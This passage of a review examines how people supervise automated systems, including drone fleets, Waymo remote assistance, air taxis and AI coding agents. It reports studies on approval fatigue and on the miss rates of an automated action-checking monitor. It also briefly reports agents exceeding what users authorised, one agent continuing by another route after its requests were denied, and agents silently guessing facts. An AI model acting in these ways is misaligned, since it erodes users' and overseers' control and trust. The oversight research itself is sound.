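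GPT-6.1 Sol's results also show how an early intervention can go wrong. Its corrections raised success by 30.6 points when it intervened live, and by 45.2 points when Canale and Soulis showed it the same failed runs afterwards and told it that they had failed. In 40 per cent of the runs, it had intervened live at an earlier step than the one it chose afterwards. Most of its live interventions made the agent read a document or an order, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. None of the other three models tested both ways had a significant gap, so the problem may be specific to this model.

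The experiment cannot show how well people would do. The agent waited while the supervisor thought, so there was no time pressure. A person would also probably tire of rereading a long record at an average of 17 checkpoints per run. The agent paused before every irreversible action, which is closer to management by consent than to management by exception. About seven in ten runs were heading for failure, far more than a supervisor of a dependable system would see.

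The scoring method could be used with people, though. Intervening early normally destroys the evidence of whether the intervention was needed, but replaying the run with and without it recovers that evidence. Nobody can rerun real air traffic, but a simulator could show controllers what would have happened if they had waited.

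## How many systems can one person supervise?

Management by exception is appealing partly because one person can oversee several systems at once. If a drone needs help only now and then, its operator can help other drones in between. But the operator then has to decide which drone to help first as well as when to step in, and the others have to wait.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers estimate how many systems one person can handle from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a system runs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to an acceptable state, including the time spent working out what is wrong. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, named the resulting number "fan-out":

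fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone flies acceptably for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is 11. The operator helps one drone, spends a minute on each of the other ten, and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

That schedule keeps the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. A 70 per cent limit would allow the operator in the example to supervise seven drones.

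The schedule also works only if the drones need help one after another. If flying times and repair times instead vary at random (exponentially) around the same averages, queueing theory gives an average wait of about two minutes before the operator starts on a drone. Two or three of the 11 drones will need help at any moment. With seven drones, the average wait falls to about 50 seconds.

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, placed simulated robots at random points in a maze and timed how long they kept making progress. This method overestimated how long people would leave the robots alone, because users redirected robots that were heading for dead ends and did not trust them to solve small problems. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks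 it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the error grew as operators' estimates of the robots' abilities became less accurate.

The number of robots one person can supervise depends on the surroundings as well as the robots. In one of Olsen and Wood's tests, people kept an average of 5.1 of the most capable robots moving when the density of obstacles was 35 per cent, and 9.1 when it was 22 per cent. An operator with the right number of robots for easy conditions may therefore have almost twice as many as they can handle when conditions get worse.

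### When every system needs help at once

Suppose fog reaches all 11 drones in the example at the same time, and each one requests help. The operator reaches the last one after 10 minutes. If each drone will come to harm after three minutes without help, the operator saves only three of the 11.

Staffing based on average demand underestimates the risk of simultaneous requests if they are treated as independent. If each of 11 drones independently needed help for one minute in every 11, all of them would need it in the same minute about once in 540,000 years. But fog over the whole area, a lost satellite signal, an error in a shared map or a bad software update can make them all need help at once.

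Sharing staff solves only part of the problem. If two operators share 22 drones instead of taking 11 each, the average wait for random requests falls from about 2.1 minutes to 1.5, because one operator can often help while the other is busy. But if all 22 drones request help at once, the last one still waits 10 minutes. A separate limit applies to such emergencies:

systems that staff can save = number of staff × time available / interaction time

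If one operator has three minutes available and each drone takes one minute, the limit is three drones, although the fan-out is 11. The safe number is the smaller of these two figures, unless the drones can do something safe while they wait.

Even this limit assumes that the operator knows which drones are in trouble. McGuire and Monarrez (2021), in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, gave ScanEagle drone operators four simulated aircraft with emergencies such as engine failures and uncontrolled climbs. Five of the six operators violated airspace limits when they managed more than one aircraft. They also misdiagnosed some errors and did not notice others. The operators described tunnel vision while handling an emergency and difficulty when two or more errors occurred together. The test was small and its emergencies were severe, but it shows why more drones can need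 help than the operator has noticed.

### Does management by exception raise the limit?

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception, with operators handling one, two or four simulated drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) summarises the results together with those of a later study by Ruff's group. Management by consent produced the best performance scores, the best situation awareness ratings and the most trust. When the automation was less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones rose, but it improved when the operator took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

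The main drawback of management by consent is that every extra drone brings more decisions to approve, and four drones may be too few to show it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared several simulator studies and found that operators managed four or five vehicles under consent. Operators managed 8 to 12 only when the automation had more autonomy over navigation or the mission.

Those higher numbers only weakly support management by exception as a form of oversight. The highest came from one-way missiles and munitions, which leave little time for a person to do anything beyond setting goals. In the study with 12 missiles, navigation was fully automatic, but the operator still approved mission decisions. Most of the studies also relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, so they do not show what share of errors an operator would catch.

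Cummings and Mitchell measured some of the delays that the basic formula leaves out. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, using one of four versions of the software. In the management-by-exception version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The researchers recorded how long drones waited for three reasons:

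| Reason for the wait | Average |
|---|---|
| The operator was working out and entering a solution for that drone | 82 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35 seconds |
| The operator was not busy, but had not noticed that the drone needed help | 264 seconds |

Cummings and Mitchell count the time spent on a solution as part of interaction time and add the other two waits to it:

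fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If waiting took four minutes in the earlier example, the fan-out would drop from 11 to 3. In the experiment, adding the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The smallest cut came with management by exception, where the computer had taken over the arming and firing but operators still failed to notice when a drone needed a new plan.

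In an earlier report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that management by exception gave the best performance on several measures, but also more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. A design can thus let one person handle more drones while making the worst errors more common. However, only three people used each version, so the size of either effect is very uncertain.

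One person can direct far more vehicles by commanding them as a group. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports on a US military research programme that deployed swarms of up to 250 drones and ground rovers. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they act independently, but a single command to many robots spreads the interaction time across all of them.

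Group commands can also help in a shared emergency, such as fog, when one order to land might be enough for every drone. They are less useful when each vehicle has a different fault, and a mistaken order affects the whole group. A swarm may also still do its job after losing a few members, but such losses are not acceptable when the vehicles carry passengers.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests. The backlog delayed responses, and in some cases the delays added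 to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves.

Waymo's cars normally drive without human approval, but a confirmation check puts them briefly under management by consent. It is fairly safe for one car to wait for an answer at one junction, but many cars waiting at once block the streets. In a post for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some of the cars were blocking one another, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

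Waymo had introduced the checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. By February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). With the whole fleet driving, the agents could keep up only if each car needed less than about 1.4 minutes of help an hour on average. If every car needed one minute of help at the same moment, the last would wait more than 40 minutes. Staff still fell behind during the power cut, even though it affected only one city and they could in principle have concentrated on it.

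The surge also affected the main way for people on the street to report a problem. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed answers on the hotline, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The hotline was therefore a poor backup, because the same event overloaded both it and the remote staff.

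Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Testimony from a Waymo director, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, fits that view. The director said the cars coped with the early stages of the blackout, but the checks overloaded staff as the outage continued into the evening. A growing queue is easy to measure, so someone watching the whole fleet might have paused the service before the backlog became severe.

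Waymo's remedy is to give its cars more information about outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions. The effect on safety depends on how often those checks caught a mistake, which Waymo has not published. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none disclosed how often their staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether one person for 43 cars is too few.

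Remote staff who each cover dozens of cars also depend on the cars to detect trouble. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the state had imposed an earlier restriction after similar incidents in May, but the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo's corrections. A car that misreads a closure may not request help, and other cars with the same software may make the same mistake.

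Waymo's own figures, which Nusca also reports, show its cars having 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But a fleet with a good average record can still be badly prepared for a day when many cars need help at once.

### One person, several aircraft

Aircraft operators also want one person to supervise several aircraft. The research alliance ASSURE (2021) reported that US rules at the time barred one person from operating several drones at once, which limited uses such as package delivery, crop monitoring and fighting wildfires. In Europe, EASA's June 2026 proposal on remote oversight was a draft for comment and did not permit one person to supervise any particular number of aircraft.

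Some planners would share the work among a team. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA paper, describes growing interest in having *m* remote pilots jointly manage *N* aircraft. The pilots have to switch their attention between aircraft as well as between tasks. As with the shared drones above, a team can even out the workload from random requests, but sharing brings little relief when every aircraft needs help for the same reason.

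Such an emergency is harder to handle when the aircraft carry passengers. An air taxi cannot pull over and wait for help, and its battery or fuel runs down until it lands. If fog closes the planned landing site, several aircraft may need the same alternative, so the pilots cannot treat the diversions as separate tasks. Suppose a pilot needs four minutes to arrange each diversion, and every aircraft must start diverting within 12 minutes. Three pilots could then handle at most nine aircraft, even if they could comfortably manage 30 on an ordinary day.

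## Does management by exception work for AI agents that write code?

A programmer can fall behind while supervising even one AI coding agent. The agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, edit code and run commands on a computer. Given a goal, such as fixing a failing test, the model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

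A permission prompt pauses this cycle until the user allows or denies the command it shows, which is management by consent. If the user turns on automatic approval, the agent runs commands without asking, and the user can only interrupt it. This is management by exception as long as the user is watching.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

People move from consent towards exception as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code use published in February. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Interruptions are measured per turn, which is one stretch of work from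 when the agent starts until it stops, while automatic approval is measured per session.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the rise in interruptions would happen without extra vigilance, because users who see every command can stop the agent by denying one and rarely need to interrupt. If automatic approval rose from 20 to 40 per cent of turns, explaining the whole rise in interruptions this way would require users to interrupt about 21 per cent of turns with automatic approval and only 1 per cent of the others. That gap seems too wide, so something else probably changed too. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

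The figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of error detection because users interrupt for other reasons too. In 32 per cent of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar emphasis when they surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. In that survey, 65 per cent said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent did so because it was about to run a risky command.

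Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by checking requests more closely. Instead, these developers tended to approve actions without close review. The February study establishes that experienced people use the agent differently, but to show that they supervise it better, Anthropic would also have to count the errors they let through.

### When people approve almost everything

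Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to permission prompts as they pile up. Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if only one command in 100 were objectionable, a perfect reviewer would approve 99. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but 3 per cent of its single actions, which is more suggestive of inattention. But a plan contains many choices and is written in ordinary language, and users may reject one only to ask for a revision.

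Many users had already stopped giving meaningful consent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permission prompts. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them, and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

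Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be more careful about approving its actions either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not significant. A harmful command may leave no trace in the code, so a good code reviewer can miss it.

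In August Anthropic reported an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a prepared environment, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared their decisions with those of auto mode, an automated check that reviews the agent's actions. The published totals imply this breakdown:

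| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the share stopped by the check stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but if the vendor did not randomise the timing, the drop may instead reflect that people who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

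Developers may catch more dangerous commands on their own projects than the testers did, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 31 per cent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 77 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Even developers who caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers would still miss most of them.

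The check's 89 per cent also calls for caution, because clearly dangerous commands are easier to recognise than the ones agents produce when they are trying to help. In an earlier test, the check missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the sessions.

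Together, these results strongly suggest that asking people to approve every action is a poor safeguard. They are much weaker evidence about management by exception, because the testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. A supervisor who receives only exceptions would see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would matter. However, testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that got past the automated check, which is a discouraging hint. Putting these people behind the check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

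### What happens to the exceptions

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend it to most Claude apps. As Anthropic describes it, the check works roughly like this:

1. Reading and searching files need no check. Nor do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later.
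2. A second AI model examines everything else, including most shell commands. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning it through.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the refusal with a reason, and either looks for a safer route or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

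The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. As with any alert threshold, reducing false alarms meant missing more harmful actions. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 harmful ones. Adding the second stage cut the false blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent.

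In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what they meant, but the check doesn't prompt them in these cases because it treats their consent as already given.

Step 5 comes close to an exception in Dekker and Woods's sense, because it responds to an agent that is failing to make progress. False blocks alone should rarely trigger it, since at a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 blocks. But when the handover comes, the user may have been doing something else for an hour. They have to work out what the agent was attempting, then go back to approving commands one at a time, which the testers did very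 badly.

The agent can also hand back control by asking a question. In the February study, Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

The best evidence on how people respond to exceptions comes from outside the company. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied all 18. A second group reviewed only ten actions, including all seven that overreached,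 because an AI model let the other eight through.

When the model chose which actions people reviewed, the share of prompts that deserved a refusal rose from 39 to 70 per cent. But people were no more careful when they had fewer and more important decisions to make. They approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions the model picked out, compared with 40 per cent when they reviewed everything.

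A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan found that this group blocked less overreach than the group that had to approve each action.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nothing was at stake, several of the extra actions were mild, and participants may have welcomed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The prompts also described each action the same way in every group, so participants were not told why the model had referred it. People might do better if they were given the reason. Ten or 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment could not show the main benefit expected of filtering.

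Refusing an action may not keep an agent within the intended limits either. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about denying an agent several requests, after which it stopped asking and continued by another method. The practitioner could not tell whether the new method respected the limits they intended.

### Errors that never trigger a prompt

Permission systems check for harmful actions. An agent can stay within its permissions and still write code that does the wrong thing, and then the user has no exception to respond to.

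Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people catch such errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed all the checks provided, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

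Beginner programmers fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although the groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which counts somewhat against the idea that experienced users develop an instinct for when to step in.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The period just after a failure is still a good time to be careful, because agents' errors seem to come in clusters.

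Agents that operate a web browser for their users cause similar trouble. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used one to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 finished with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed.

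In a later test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a new display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. In an intermediate study, participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process had looked reasonable.

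Developers take similar shortcuts in their own work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, which is the mistake the hidden defects were designed to expose.

### How an agent differs from an aircraft

A coding agent can usually stop and wait for consent, which takes time but seldom creates danger, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying while its crew works out what is wrong. Once the agent starts a command, however, there may be no time to intervene. A pilot who feels the nose drop can pull back, but a deletion can finish in a fraction of a second. The user or an automated check has to approve or block such actions before they start.

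Most of what an agent does can be undone. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each, so at the same rate an irreversible action would occur about once every three sessions. This rough estimate combines figures from different products. For the other 99 per cent of actions, people have until someone relies on the result to intervene, which may be days. Programmers can restore an earlier version of their code at any time, but first they have to find out that something is wrong with it.

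The biggest disadvantage of agents compared with aircraft is that they are harder to check. A pilot can compare two airspeed readings in a couple of seconds. To check an agent's code, a developer has to understand work that someone else designed, and 69 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Claude Code produces an average of 2,400 words of output per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute, while the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. With those two times, the fan-out formula gives about 1.1, which means that someone who read everything would have time for one agent and almost none to spare.

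Users therefore have to be selective, but few of them seem to want to hear only about exceptions. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, reports a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and only two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. At a milestone, the user judges a finished piece of work, which is closer to reviewing a plan than to approving a command. This preference doesn't show that people catch more errors that way.

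## Which designs and training help supervisors catch errors and take over?

Most remedies for missed errors strengthen one of the four steps of oversight: noticing, diagnosing, deciding or acting. Much design work has focused on noticing and diagnosing, usually by changing what the supervisor sees. These changes often make supervisors faster or more confident but do not always help them find more errors.

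### Showing what the system intends

Supervisors can monitor a system more easily if they can see its next step as well as its current one. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports on a forum where airline captain Dave McKenney argued that pilots need to be able to predict what the automation is doing so that they can anticipate changes. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a plan that the user and the agent agree on before work begins. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an interface that lets the user edit such a plan for a web-browsing agent and then shows how many steps the agent has completed. The designers expected that people could then watch the agent less closely.

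An agent can make mistakes even when carrying out a good plan. The agent that guessed the price of a child's aquarium ticket may have been following a sensible plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not give them an appropriate level of trust.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its process, a summary with citations, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found the most errors with the list and the fewest with the flowchart, perhaps because a flowchart draws attention to whether the overall process looks reasonable.

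The researchers then built the list into the fuller display described in the previous section. Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they caught an error, the new display cut the average time from 271 to 230 seconds. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the ordinary one.

The display's green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. They reflected only the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display still showed a tick.

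Written explanations have a similar weakness. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people could find errors in an AI model's step-by-step reasoning. Participants' trust correlated strongly with their agreement with the model's answer (0.82) and negatively with error detection (−0.45). The second correlation does not prove that trust made people careless, because noticing an error also lowers trust. But participants often reported high trust in reasoning whose flaws they had missed.

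### Showing how much margin is left

Displays of a system's limits have helped drivers take over in driving simulators. Seppelt and Lee (2007), in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*, studied a system that keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead but can brake only moderately. Their display continuously showed how the gap was changing and how soon the cars would collide. When the system could not brake hard enough, drivers with the display braked faster and more consistently than drivers without it.

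A machine can also report its growing difficulty directly, as Dekker and Woods recommend. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 people ride in a simulated self-driving car in snow. Some could see the car's estimate of its ability to keep driving. These people took control faster than the others when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

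That combination is attractive because it suggests that people can save their attention for when the system is performing poorly. But it also makes them more dependent on the display. If the car's estimate of its own ability is wrong, a driver who has been looking elsewhere is less prepared to take over than one who never had the display.

### Planting faults for people to find

Even a good display does not help if the supervisor has stopped looking for errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

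Many airports use software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag, then tells the screener about the added image after they respond. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that this makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures how well they perform.

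Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students looked for a letter T among L shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T, among the 250 real ones and gave students feedback after they responded to each extra display. The students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare.

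Eye tracking showed that the students looked more readily at shapes resembling the planted target but did not inspect more of each display, which may explain why planting targets helped. As a result, the benefit was greatest for the kind of target the researchers planted most often. Planting faults may therefore do little to help supervisors catch a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared planting targets with having two people read each image, keeping the total workload the same. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. In their more realistic experiment, which used simulated tumours, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell tumours from other shapes stayed about the same. Unlike a letter T, a faint tumour can be mistaken for something else even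 when someone looks at it, so expecting more tumours probably leads people to report more doubtful shapes. Planting targets can still be worthwhile if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

The workload depends on how rare real faults are. To raise the share of cases containing a fault from *p* to *q*, the organisation must add

(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *q*)

planted cases for each real one. If one real case in 1,000 contains a fault and the target is 10 per cent, that means 110 planted faults per 1,000 real cases, or 11 per cent more work. The planting also has to continue. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a short burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen trials.

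Planting fake errors is easier with AI coding agents than with aircraft. An agent can wait while its user responds to a fake command, but showing a flight crew a false altitude during approach would be dangerous. Anthropic's test of permission prompts planted only one dangerous command per session, so it cannot show whether planting them regularly would make people more careful.

### Correcting a system without taking over

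Supervisors who have found a problem need a response that fits it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a truck's automatic braking system, which may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch the system off where this happens and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a preset time, after which it resumes and notifies the driver.

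Herrmann calls such a temporary correction an intervention, to distinguish it from an emergency stop or a permanent change of settings. The simplest intervention is a pause, such as halting automatic parking while children walk past. The driver could also steer by hand for a few seconds, or tell the car to turn further from a tree. More demanding interventions change rules for later cases or for several connected systems. If people keep making the same correction, the designers should probably change the system itself.

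Small corrections leave the supervisor with less to take over, and people may make them sooner because they are less disruptive than a shutdown. But Herrmann derived the scheme by analysis and did not test it on users. After a timed pause, the system may also resume while the driver still needs it off.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers let people redirect an AI agent partway through a task without ending the whole workflow. It also calls for stronger measures, from slowing or pausing the agent to isolating it and shutting it down. These controls should work outside the agent's reasoning, so it cannot tamper with them.

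Stopping an agent cleanly can be difficult. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that designers have to decide what happens to an action already under way. The agent could abandon it at once, finish the current step or undo what it has done. If a coding agent is halfway through renaming a function across 40 files, abandoning the job may leave a program that does not run.

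Redirection also depends on whether the agent adapts to the new instruction. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a way to measure this for web agents. The researchers let an agent finish a task, then replay the same run and insert a new user message at a chosen fraction of the way through, which lets them compare interruptions across tasks of different lengths. In studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent struggled to backtrack when users changed a request.

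The strongest evidence for small corrections comes from Canale and Soulis's experiment with replacement actions, although its supervisors were AI models. Human developers often steer earlier. Dhanorkar found that they set limits before giving an agent its task, and revise its plan or suggest a solution before it starts work. Steering early can prevent errors the developer foresees, but it takes effort on tasks that would have gone well anyway.

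### Returning work to the human

Designers can let a person take over in several steps. Airlines teach pilots to reduce automation gradually, for example by replacing a programmed route with a simple heading before disconnecting the autopilot. This avoids a jump in workload, but the pilot has to know which part of the automation is at fault. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the autopilot was following the approach path well while the autothrottle was at idle, so reducing the autopilot first would have left the autothrottle at idle.

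Designers can also make the transition smoother. Mike Carriker, a Boeing test pilot quoted by Rosenkrans, described a change of flight-control mode without a bump that the pilot can feel. A smooth change would have spared the crew of the China Airlines 747 the sudden force on the controls. But it also removes a cue that something has changed, so the system needs to announce a smooth handover conspicuously.

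Adaptive automation changes the division of work during normal operation. It may return a task to the person on a schedule, or when measurements suggest that their attention is slipping. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in a flight simulation. Participants caught few failures of an automated engine monitor during the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. This group caught significantly more of the later failures than people who had used the automation throughout.

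The improvement was similar whether everyone received the manual period or only those who had been monitoring poorly. The manual period temporarily adds work, which the supervisor may not be able to take on if other systems need attention.

Adaptive automation can also surprise people, because they have to notice each change in the division of work. Pilots in the study by Sarter and colleagues often missed automatic mode changes. Scheduling a change for a quiet period seems safer than letting the software trigger one when the person is under stress, but a scheduled change can't relieve someone who suddenly has too much to do.

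### Training with a machine that fails

Experiencing a failure changes people's behaviour more than hearing that one could happen. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid alerted the students to faults and diagnosed the causes. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and an experimenter made sure they knew.

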